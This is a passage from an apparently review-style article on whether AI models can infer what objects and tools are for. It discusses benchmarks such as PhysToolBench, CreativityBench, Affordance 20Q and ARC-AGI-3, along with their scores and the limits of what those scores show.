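| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |

The nine-option condition rules out a simple strategy in which a model works out that the objects that go with the missing tool are always wrong, then chooses at random from the rest. This strategy would score 50% with four options, which is close to what the two older models scored, but only 20% with nine, because four of the remaining five objects are irrelevant. GPT-4o's 71% is far above that.

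Claude 3.5's drop from 75.3% with words to 47.3% with pictures is harder to interpret. The physical problem was the same in both conditions, so Claude presumably had the knowledge it needed. It may have misidentified some pictures, or it may have identified them correctly and then reasoned less well. Either way, a model's score on written questions can be a poor guide to how well it will do when the objects are shown in pictures.

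GPT-3.5 chose the saucepan in three of ten attempts and GPT-4o in eight. The models' explanations suggest where the older ones went wrong, although a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the pan's flat, heavy base and the grip its handle gives. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also mentioned the base, but others included the objection that saucepans are for cooking.

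Another problem was to carry water without a glass, using a swimming cap, a plate, a fork or some rubber bands. GPT-4o chose the cap every time, explaining that it would hold water if turned upside down. GPT-3.5 chose it once in ten attempts. In one answer it rejected the cap because swimming caps are for keeping water out, even though a material that keeps water out will also keep it in. This looks a lot like functional fixedness, because the answer included the relevant fact about the material but tied it to the cap's usual use.

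Both models failed when they had to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. The right answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. The models usually chose a vegetable peeler, rejecting the ruler because it isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take experience handling objects to know that a thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber even if it is blunt. That is plausible, but the result comes from only one problem, and a peeler does have a blade. The people who chose something else may have had a reasonable plan.

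About two thirds of the people in the first experiment said they had solved the problems by visualising them. Most of the rest said they had reasoned about the objects' properties. If these reports are accurate, people were doing something like physical inference. Nobody has comparable evidence about the models.

### Noticing that a tool is broken

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 multimodal models with over 1,000 pictures. Each picture shows several numbered objects, and the model must choose which it needs for a task, or answer "none" if nothing will do. An image generator produced about 90% of the pictures, and the researchers photographed the rest.

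The questions have three levels of difficulty. Easy questions need only the usual tool for the job. Medium questions require choosing between similar tools, combining tools, or noticing that the obvious tool is damaged. In Hard questions, the usual tool is missing and the model has to find a substitute. Five people also took the test. The table gives the lowest and highest human scores and the scores of GPT-5, which did best overall.

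| Type of question | Example | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A kitchen knife for cutting vegetables | 92–96% | 90% |
| Medium: similar tools | A cast-iron pan for very high heat | 88–94% | 64% |
| Medium: combining tools | Batteries for a remote control | 85–91% | 50% |
| Medium: damaged tools | A plunger with a crack in it | 90–94% | 37% |
| Hard: substitutes | A coin for turning a screw | 82–89% | 46% |
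| Overall | | 88–93% | 62% |

The questions about damaged tools best separate recall from physical inference, because recall gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that only retrieves a plunger's usual function will choose a cracked plunger to unblock a drain. A model that works out what the plunger would do should reject it, because air would escape through the crack. GPT-5 did very well on the Easy questions and badly on the damaged-tool questions, as expected if it relied mainly on recall.

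Another explanation for GPT-5's mistakes on damaged tools is that it didn't detect the damage. Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to cut each object out of the picture, giving the model a closer view before it answered. GPT-5's score on damaged tools rose from 37% to 55%, and GPT-4o's from 36% to 46%. So some of the models' mistakes came from failing to detect damage, rather than from errors about its effects, such as what a crack does to a plunger. But GPT-5 still scored far below the human testers.

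The scores for damaged tools also depend on how readily a model answers "none". The highest score, 56%, went to Prismatic-7B, a small model that got only 7% of the Easy questions right. Zhang and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it tended to answer "none" whatever the picture showed. Something similar may explain part of the difference between better models. Grok-4 got 52% on damaged tools but only 74% on Easy questions, while OpenAI's o3 got 23% on damaged tools and 93% on Easy questions. A more informative test would show each model an intact plunger and a cracked one, and give credit only if it accepts the first and rejects the second.

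GPT-5 scored 46% on substitutes in PhysToolBench, while GPT-4o scored 86% on the 20 problems by Gjerde and colleagues. The difference comes from the tests, since GPT-4o scored only 44% on PhysToolBench's Hard questions. In PhysToolBench, the model has to find the objects in a cluttered picture, may have to combine several of them, and isn't told whether a solution exists.

### The right object and the wrong part

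In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked models to name both an object and the part to use, and to explain how to use it. A key, for example, can cut the tape on a parcel, but only with its serrated edge. They asked for these details because someone who answers only "the key" might know this, or might just have a vague idea that keys open things.

The researchers started each problem from its solution. First they had GPT-5.2 divide about 3,800 household objects into parts and describe each part's shape, material, condition and possible uses. They then picked a use, such as cutting with a key's edge, and had GPT-5.2 write a situation that called for it. Finally they added 3 to 12 other objects, after checking that none offered a better solution. This produced about 14,000 problems. The models being tested received written descriptions of all the parts, so they didn't have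 to recognise objects in pictures or recall what the objects were made of.

On average, the ten models picked the right object 51.5% of the time, but picked both the right object and the right part only 19.1% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62.5% and 25.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.1% and 18.2%.

Even when a model picked the right part, its explanation of the mechanism was often incomplete. Qian and colleagues had another AI model grade these explanations, which averaged 3.0 out of 5 for correctness. The explanations were weakest on what must be true of the thing the tool acts on. For example, broken glass cuts only things softer than glass. In a sample of the wrong answers, the same grader most often found that the model had chosen an object whose shape, material or mechanics didn't suit the job. It also found many answers that relied on features the object didn't have.

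People did badly on these problems too. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds attempted 100 of them. They found the right object 45.0% of the time and the right part 14.6% of the time, which is below the average for the models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. The answer key may also be too narrow. When people compared their own answers with the official ones, they rated the official ones 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness. These people know how objects behave despite scoring 14.6%, so it would be unfair to conclude from the models' 19.1% that they lack physical understanding.

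Comparing problems within the test is more informative. Models did better when the unusual use was fairly common or natural than when it was rare. Models that were partly retrieving uses people have written about would show this pattern, because common uses appear in more texts. But common uses may also be common because they work well, which would make them easier to find by physical inference. Human scores varied less with how common the use was, but people gave so few right answers that their scores had little room to vary.

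The same team made a version with pictures, in which the model receives an image of a scene and can request a closer view of any object or part. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 found the right object in 43.5% of the 333 problems, and both the right object and the right part in 19.2%. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, found both in 24.0%. Common uses were no easier than rare ones in this version, so the pattern that suggested recall is not reliable.

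GPT-5.4 looked closely at fewer than two objects per problem before answering, which partly explains its low score. But looking more often wasn't enough. In three quarters of the problems where Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one.

Qian and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 868 other problems, using examples of good searches and of persuasive but mistaken reasoning to avoid. Its score for finding the right object and part rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, more than double GPT-5.4's. None of the objects in the training problems appeared in the test, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It may have learned to check an object's properties before choosing it. But the training problems and the test came from the same collection of machine-written descriptions, so the model may also have learned what kind of answer tends to be marked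 correct.

### Trade tools and newer models

A benchmark from June 2026 has a confusingly similar name, PhysTool-Bench. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to test 13 models on pictures of workshops, kitchens, farms and clinics. Each picture shows about nine tools, and the task requires about three of them. For example, to prepare a wooden shelf, the model has to choose a handsaw, a plane and a vacuum cleaner in that order, and it scores nothing if it leaves one out or adds another.

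Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, with 21.0% of its answers exactly right, followed by GPT-5.2 with 10.7%. Gemini models helped write the problems and check the answer key, which may have given Gemini-3.1-Pro an advantage. One member of the research team tried 100 of the problems and got 38% right overall and 75% right on the ones they rated most familiar.

That difference suggests that the test depends heavily on knowing how people in a trade normally work. The correct answer is each tool's standard use, so people may do well entirely from recall, or badly because they have never repaired ceramics.

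Ma and colleagues argue that the models' main weakness is in understanding what tools are for rather than in seeing them. They examined 100 of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures. When asked to list everything in the picture, the model had named 41% of the tools it left out of its answers. Another 37% were clearly visible, but it had never named them, and the remaining 22% were too small or partly hidden. By this count, though, the model failed to identify more than half of the tools it left out.

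Newer models have superseded all the ones in these tests, so the scores show only what GPT-4o, GPT-5 and their contemporaries could do. The closest recent evidence comes from *ToolDex*, a different test for which Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed people doing tabletop jobs with both ordinary tools and substitutes. A model sees the objects on the table and lists every one that could do the job. In results published in November 2026 for 180 of the recordings, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored 80%, compared with 66% for GPT-5-mini.

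The scoring was generous. An answer counted as correct if any object on the model's list was the one the person had used, so a model that listed everything on the table would have got full marks. CreativityBench was scored more strictly, which can account for much of the gap between these results and the scores of about 20% on that test. The gap is therefore not good evidence of progress.

GPT-6 Astra was also much better than the other models at marking where its chosen tool was in the picture. Its rectangles overlapped the correct ones by 89%, compared with 64% for the next best model and 1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

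Models had more trouble describing how to use a tool than choosing the right one. When Elmoghany and colleagues asked models to draw the path a tool should follow, the paths were usually sensible for pushing and cutting, but less often for actions with repeated movements. Gemini Robotics-ER, a model intended for controlling robots, correctly drew a path towards a pestle and mortar to crush some nuts, but left out the grinding.

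### Why recall remains possible

Gjerde and colleagues wrote their own problems to avoid contamination, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have memorised the questions and answers. But the model may still have read about the use itself. For example, people have long turned screws with coins and written about it in household tips, repair guides and stories. A model that has read any of these can answer the PhysToolBench question about the screw by recall, even though the picture is new.

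Some of the other substitutes, such as a swimming cap for carrying water, are probably much rarer in print. But nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company doesn't publish its training data, and Gjerde and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee their problems are completely new. They also note that the general idea of using an object for something unusual must be familiar to the models.

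A model that knows what objects look like could also solve some of the 20 problems by matching the shape of the right answer to that of the missing tool, even though people seldom mention the two together. One problem is to beat the dust out of a rug, and the right answer is a tennis racket, which looks very much like a rug beater. Another is to roll out pizza dough, and the right answer is a baseball bat. The saucepan and the swimming cap are better examples, because neither looks much like the tool it replaces.

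Even if GPT-4o had never read about anyone carrying water in a swimming cap, it could have read that swimming caps are waterproof and stretchy, since shops describe them that way. Working out that an upturned cap will hold water takes more than recall, because the model has to combine these properties to predict a result. Gjerde and colleagues make a good case that GPT-4o did something like this. GPT-3.5 usually had the necessary facts too, but failed because it didn't apply them to the new use. If the facts alone were enough, the older model should have done better.

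This is a limited kind of physical inference, because the model gets the properties from the object's name. Someone looking at a mote spoon for the first time has to judge from its appearance that the handle is stiff and the holes go all the way through. A model given the words "swimming cap" can recall the cap's properties instead, and it can do the same with a clear picture once it recognises the cap. A model could be very good at reasoning from known properties and still be unable to work out a use for an object that has no name.

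The answers also show very little about what the model predicts will happen. Choosing the saucepan over a screwdriver, like choosing a pierced spoon over a solid one, shows which object the model ranks higher but not its prediction of how well that object would work.

Researchers can make recall less useful while still asking about familiar objects. One way is to ask about the cracked plunger, for which the usual answer is wrong. They could also ask about a saucepan made of foil or a knitted swimming cap. Other researchers go further and hide what the object is, or invent one, so that the model has no name to help it recall a use.

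## Tests of AI models on hidden or invented objects

In *Affordance 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a game of twenty questions in which a model has to work out what an object can do by asking about its physical properties. The model never learns what the object is, because a model that reads the words "swimming cap" can recall that swimming caps are waterproof.

### Twenty questions about a hidden object

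At the start of each game, the model sees eight candidate affordances, such as "pierce through", "store liquid" and "conduct heat". One is true of the hidden object and the other seven are distractors. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The model asks a yes-or-no question about one property of the object's material, shape, size or surface.
2. A second AI model, the checker, rejects the question if it asks about the object's use or kind ("Is it a tool?") or about two properties at once.
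3. A third model, the oracle, which has a description of the object, answers yes or no.

The player can guess at any point and must guess after 20 questions. The player loses after one wrong guess or three rejected questions in a row.

Jiang and colleagues made 1,009 games from 454 human-made objects and 59 affordances. They left out anything that a player couldn't work out from the permitted questions, such as a microwave's ability to heat food, which depends on hidden parts. The game is therefore about affordances, not functions. If the hidden object is a knife and the right answer is "pierce through", it doesn't matter whether the knife's maker meant it for piercing.

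Five people played about 30% of the games, and 15 models played all of them. The table shows some of their results and those of a program that always asks the same 20 common questions. Random guessing would solve 12.5% of games.

| Player | Games solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
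| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 18.6 |
| Same 20 questions every time | 24.8% | 20.0 |

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the gap of 18 points between people and the best model may have changed.

The oracle also makes mistakes. It agreed with people on 93.4% of a sample of 300 questions, but on only 84.8% of those about size. If its errors are independent, about half of ten-question games would include at least one wrong answer. These errors may have lowered all the scores, but they probably don't explain the differences between models. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a slightly more accurate oracle for six of the models, no score changed by more than 2.6 points.

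Models did best when one property was enough to determine the answer. They solved 55.2% of the games about conducting heat, where it is usually enough to know that the object is metal. They solved only 3.8% of the games about sinking in water, which is worse than guessing. Whether something sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water, and players are not allowed to ask about weight directly.

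### One game and the value of a question

In one game the hidden object was a knife and the right answer was "pierce through". DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough evidence for this answer after three questions but asked all 20 before guessing correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence after five questions and still guessed wrong.

DeepSeek then played the same game with rules that another model had written from databases of common knowledge. The rule for piercing required a part that is thin, pointed and rigid, or tapered and metal, or a long metal cylinder. With these rules, DeepSeek won in two turns. The piercing rule resembles Stark and Bowyer's definition of a chair and is just as fallible, since a long metal pipe would satisfy it.

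To measure how useful a question is, Jiang and colleagues take ten typical objects for each candidate affordance and see which of them fit the answers so far. Each candidate's share, *b*(*a*), is the number of its objects that still fit, divided by the total for all eight candidates. The information gain of turn *t* is

IG = Σ *b*ₜ(*a*) log₂( *b*ₜ(*a*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*a*) )

where the sum is over the candidates.

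For example, all eight candidates start with a share of 1/8. Suppose the player asks whether the object has a sharp point, and the oracle answers yes. If the only objects with a sharp point are eight piercing objects and two that can hang from above, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2. The gain is 0.8 × log₂(6.4) + 0.2 × log₂(1.6), or about 2.3 bits out of a possible 3. The player then asks whether the surface is smooth, and the answer leaves four piercing objects and one hanging object. Half of the objects are gone, but the shares haven't changed, so the gain from this second question is zero.

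By this measure, models asked fairly useful questions in the first five turns, usually starting with the material. After that the gain fell towards zero, although the models kept asking about new properties.

A large gain can lead away from the right answer. If the hidden object were a fish hook and the answer were "hang from above", the question about the sharp point would still gain 2.3 bits, but it would make the wrong candidate look much more likely.

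### Three checks for recall

Jiang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the game prevents recall. They first turned 295 of the games into ordinary multiple-choice questions that gave the object's name. Models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than on the same games with the name hidden. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the name provides a shortcut. The name clearly helps, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure recall alone. A model that knows the object is a knife also knows that it is rigid, thin and sharp, and could reason from those properties. In the multiple-choice version, it also doesn't have to think of any questions.

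A model might also work out from the answers that the object is a knife, then recall what knives do. To test this, the researchers took 200 games that each of four models had won, showed the model its own questions and the answers, and asked it to name the object. The models named it correctly in only 3.5% to 9.2% of these games. This is good evidence that they hadn't identified the exact object, but they may not have needed to. A model that mistakes the knife for a dagger can still get the right answer by recalling what daggers do.

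For the third check, the researchers changed the object's properties in 30 games so that one of the distractors became the right answer. For instance, they might make a bladed tool soft and flexible. The original answer stayed on the list as a distractor.

| Model | Original games won, out of 30 | Altered games won, out of 30 | Altered games lost by choosing the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
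| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The models rarely chose the original answer. DeepSeek did so in five of its 21 losses, and choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced about three. But the models weren't told that the object was normally a hard blade, so they had little reason to choose that answer. The check shows that their choices depended on the content of the answers. Telling a model that the object is a knife made of soft rubber would be a harder test.

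### Knowing the answer or knowing what to ask

A player could know what sharp, rigid things do and still lose this game by asking poor questions. Jiang and colleagues also tested a program called Entropy-Max, which asks the question it expects to narrow down the eight candidates most. It solved 51.2% of the games in an average of 4.6 turns, beating every model.

Jiang and colleagues take this to show that narrowing the candidates isn't enough, because the program often settled on the wrong one. But the result also supports the objection. Entropy-Max looks up the typical objects for each affordance in a table, as the servant with the card index looked up when to ring the bell, and does no physical inference. If a table and a good way of choosing questions can beat the best model by five points, a high score on this game isn't strong evidence of a world model.

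On the other hand, the 51.2% reflects more than skill at asking questions, because the table already links properties to affordances. A player who asked excellent questions but didn't know what the answers implied would have to guess at the end.

There is some evidence that both skills matter. MiniMax had asked enough questions before it guessed wrong about the knife, so its questions weren't the problem. But the people often got stuck around the tenth turn with two or three candidates left, and then guessed. Some said they couldn't think of a question that would separate the candidates. Their score of 64.2% therefore probably understates how well they can judge what an object with known properties can do.

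The written rules specify which properties matter, so they might have helped to separate the two skills, but they also made models favour candidates that had a rule. Scores rose by an average of 17.7 points when the right answer had a rule and fell by 25 points when it didn't. The rules raised the scores of the nine models that started below 30% by about 4 to 15 points, but lowered the scores of five of the six stronger models. A simpler way to separate the skills would be to give every player the same list of answers and ask only for the final choice.

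Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a player can judge an object's properties by eye, because the oracle supplies them.

### Invented objects with made-up names

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures of 90 objects, which they made with an image generator. Thirty were familiar, 30 were combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 were designed not to resemble anything real. All 90 got made-up names, so a chair became a "blomwich". The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by changing the object's colour, deforming its shape or removing parts.

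Five models learned the names from a single example. They used the new names most readily for the fully novel objects and least readily for objects they already had a word for.

The researchers also asked 30 people and the models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an original and an altered version could both have the same made-up name. The people made 2,400 judgements. Shape and missing parts affected both groups' ratings more than colour did, much like the shape bias in children. But the models extended names too widely. Halfway through the sequence of deformations or removed parts, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. One small model, Qwen2-VL, sometimes seemed to accept any pair, giving a rating of 6 in 30% of cases where the two pictures showed completely different objects.

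By the last step, people rated the altered novel objects about two points lower than the altered familiar ones, while the models treated the two much the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of familiar kinds as having a deeper identity that survives changes in appearance, while models mostly go by visual similarity. Function may also contribute to the difference. People know that a chair without armrests can still be sat on, but they haven't been told what a dax does, so any missing part could be essential to its function.

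The study tests only naming. Neither the people nor the models learned what any of the invented objects were for, and the researchers didn't ask them to guess. In contrast, the children who played with a "gidget" could find out what its flap did before deciding what else was a gidget.

*MEBench*, by Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), tests an even narrower ability. It uses 64 computer-generated objects with random materials and colours, placed among toys in realistic rooms. The model gets a question such as "Where is the dax?" Children usually solve such problems by assuming that each thing has only one name. If they know the words for the dog and the car, they infer that the dax is the other object.

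The score runs from −1 to 1 and counts only cases in which the model recognised the toys. If a model puts the new name on the novel object 60% of the time and on a toy 20% of the time, it scores (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5. The best model, CogVLM, scored 0.472 with one toy in the scene but 0.050 with two. Gemini 2.0 scored −0.063 and −0.419. However, Gemini failed to mark any location for the novel object nearly 90% of the time. The formula excludes these cases, so Gemini's scores are based on a small share of its answers.

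A model could get full marks on MEBench without knowing anything about the novel object except that it isn't a dog or a car. The test shows how models learn words, but not whether they can infer an object's function.

Several other studies also stop at names or shapes:

- Mo, Li and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Model Meets New Knowledge*, showed three early models invented animals and fruits in 2024. When asked to name an elephant with an eagle's wings, a model would answer "elephant" without remarking on the wings.
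- Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, took new photographs of toy blocks to avoid contamination. Models tended to extend made-up names by shape more than by colour, especially when they saw pictures instead of reading descriptions. The photographs were new, but a cube is hardly a novel object.
- *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) uses "nonsense" objects among its test items. The task is to tell which of three images shows a different object from the other two.

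To work out what an object does from a picture, a model has to perceive its shape, but that isn't enough. Models may also have particular trouble with things they can't name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models neglect visual detail in favour of categories they have words for. That would be a serious handicap with an object like the mote spoon, because a model that classes it as a spoon could easily overlook its pointed handle.

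### Objects missing from image collections

Real objects that AI models are unlikely to have encountered would be easier to use. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for such objects in Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household life in 63 countries. They grouped the objects by everyday function. People sleep on a bed in France, a woven cot called a charpai in Nepal and a straw mat in Malawi, and Dollar Street had labelled all three "bed". The resulting atlas covers 46 functions and 288 objects.

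The researchers looked for the 100 objects that appeared least often, such as the calabash, in the category lists of seven well-known image collections. ImageNet's list included eight of them, and the much longer Open Images list included 61. Thirty-four of the objects were on none of the seven lists.

They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP is usually better at finding objects from richer households. When the researchers replaced names like "stove" with functions like "an object that provides heat for cooking food", the gap between richer and poorer households shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. CLIP also found some stoves that it had missed when given the name, but it found fewer of the right pictures overall. When asked for an object that cleans dishes and utensils, it returned pictures of dishes and utensils. It seems to have matched the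 nouns in the description, so even its successes with stoves may have come from the words "heat" and "cooking" rather than from inferring what the objects do.

An object missing from these lists may still be familiar to a model. The researchers compared lists of category names, and a collection can contain pictures of an object without having a category for it. For example, all 100 objects came from Dollar Street's photographs, yet only five were on its list.

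CLIP also learned from a separate, very large set of captioned images, so the gaps in ImageNet or Open Images don't show what was missing from its training data. Models trained on text could have learned about these objects without any pictures. Nwatu and colleagues found at least one published source for every use in the atlas, mostly in ethnographic studies, so a model's training text might have mentioned, for example, that people in some places clean their teeth with charcoal.

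*Polytropos* (2026) asks the model directly whether it recognises a particular museum object and can give its title, museum and catalogue number. A correct catalogue number would be strong evidence of contamination. But a "no" for George Smith's mote spoon would not show that the spoon is novel, because the question specifically excludes recognising the general kind of object, and the model may still know what mote spoons are for.

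### Asking what an invented object is for

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test that shows AI models invented objects and asks what they are for. The tests with invented objects ask about names or shapes, and the tests about use rely on real objects. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), for example, asks models how to operate devices they see in videos, but they have to look up the manuals to answer. Ma and colleagues included 2,678 different trade tools, many of them obscure. Most of the models' mistakes came from choosing a similar tool in the same picture, so they may have been relying on resemblance. But people in the trade know all of these tools and have presumably written about many of them, so models may have read about their uses.

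One difficulty is deciding what counts as a right answer. An image generator can draw a "lopsided hourglass" with extra parts, but nobody designed the object to do anything, and it may be impossible to build. The psychologists who made the gidget started from a mechanism and built an object around it, which takes much more work than generating a picture. The objects in MEBench might be a better starting point because they are three-dimensional computer models. A researcher could choose a material for one of them, ask an AI model whether the object would hold water or hook a ring, and check the answer in a physics simulator.

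## Finding out what things do by acting on them

A model that sees a picture of an invented object and predicts that it will hold water gets one guess. If the model could pour water in and watch, it could learn from a wrong guess and try again. Success at this shows less about what the model already knew and more about whether it can build a world model of something nobody has told it about.

As with the blocked teapot, an agent does well if it learns something it can use next time and needs few attempts to do so. Robots can also learn by trial, but new games are easier to invent than new objects, and researchers can count every action in a game.

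### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win.

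In one game, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing ones, so players couldn't recall what an object does. General ideas about gravity and bouncing may still help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

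Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves 55 more for its competitions. The unpublished games are harder, and most work differently from the public ones.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve all of the games.

The score compares the agent with first-time human players. For each level, *h* is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who finished it, and *a* is the number the agent took. The score for the level is

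S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more because the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on.

Suppose people need 10, 20 and 30 actions to finish a game's three levels, and the agent needs 10, 40 and 30. The agent's level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/6, or 75%. If it had never finished the third level, it would have scored (1 + 0.5)/6, or 25%. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so an agent that finished only the first two levels could score at most 3/6, or 50%, however few actions it used.

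Trying everything is a poor strategy. Because of the squaring, an agent that takes five times as many actions as people scores only 4% for the level, and ARC Prize stops it at that point.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how scores on the unpublished games have changed.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
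| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 set a record in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the software around the model. Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 2.6%, so not every recent model does well.

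ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs from the spring, which researchers studied with AI tools before checking the findings by hand. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 learned how to turn the bucket and dip it, but never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

Models also relied on resemblance to familiar games. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves on that theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push things, and it never recovered. An agent can therefore win a level with a false world model, which is a good reason to test agents on several levels.

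Some of the models' confusion probably came from the software that connected them to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. A person would also find the games much harder if they forgot their theory after each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves too.

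When OpenAI's researchers changed the software to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

One might object that this gives the model special help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but rules out software built for the benchmark.

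ARC Prize now reports results both with the model's reasoning preserved by the software and with only the model's own notes kept. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the gap between the two is largest when the model does little reasoning before each move. At the "low" setting, it scored 98.0% with its reasoning preserved and 17.5% with only its notes. An agent can't revise a guess it has forgotten, so the scores with preserved reasoning are better evidence of what the model can find out.

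GPT-6 Astra, run at its highest reasoning setting with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have been winning by blind search. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a program that learned which actions would change the picture and otherwise relied largely on luck.

Practice on similar games may have helped the newer models. Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for an earlier set of ARC puzzles without being given it, which suggests that those puzzles were in its training data. There is no comparable evidence about the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games. Practice could teach a model how to explore a new game, but it would still have to discover what that game's objects do.

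### Discovering rules and using them

A low score can mean that the agent didn't discover the rules, or that it discovered them but planned badly. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) separates these possibilities using 70 games made of short strings of text. In one game, the player knows that the letter *n* can build a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a new barrier. The player can discover by experimenting that standing on a wavy line makes the bridge three times as long.

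Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers told it the rules and the goal, but no strategy, it won 69. So the main difficulty in these games was finding out what things do.

Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored only 0.4% on the unpublished games in their usual form. The researchers conclude that ARC-AGI-3 partly tests visual perception. But their software also preserved the model's reasoning, and they tested only five games, so the change from pictures to text may not explain the whole difference.

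### Writing the guess as a program

In most of these tests, researchers have to work out from an agent's moves or notes what it believes about the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had the agent write its beliefs as a program. Schema is software that lets a language model work as follows:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what the screen will show after any action.
2. Schema runs the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
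3. The model uses the program to search for a series of actions that should reach a goal or test an uncertain rule.
4. Schema carries out the actions one at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange when the player moved it over a marker. The key turned blue, so the model had to add a rule about what the marker does.

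Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema, and 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding software. That software already let it keep notes and run code, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the public games are the easier ones and anyone can study them, so ARC Prize keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard.

To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

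| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No automatic search for plans | 59.2% |
| No checking during a plan | 52.4% |

Checking predictions while carrying out a plan made the most difference. In one game without this checking, the model acted as if it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

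Accurate predictions were also not enough to play well. In one level, the version without automatic search started with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 past moves, but still needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version.

The program is a world model in the predictive sense. Anyone can run it to see what it predicts for a state the agent has never encountered, without having to extract probabilities from the agent's choices as Richens and colleagues did. However, Schema requires the model to write this program, so the program's existence doesn't show that a model playing without Schema has anything similar.

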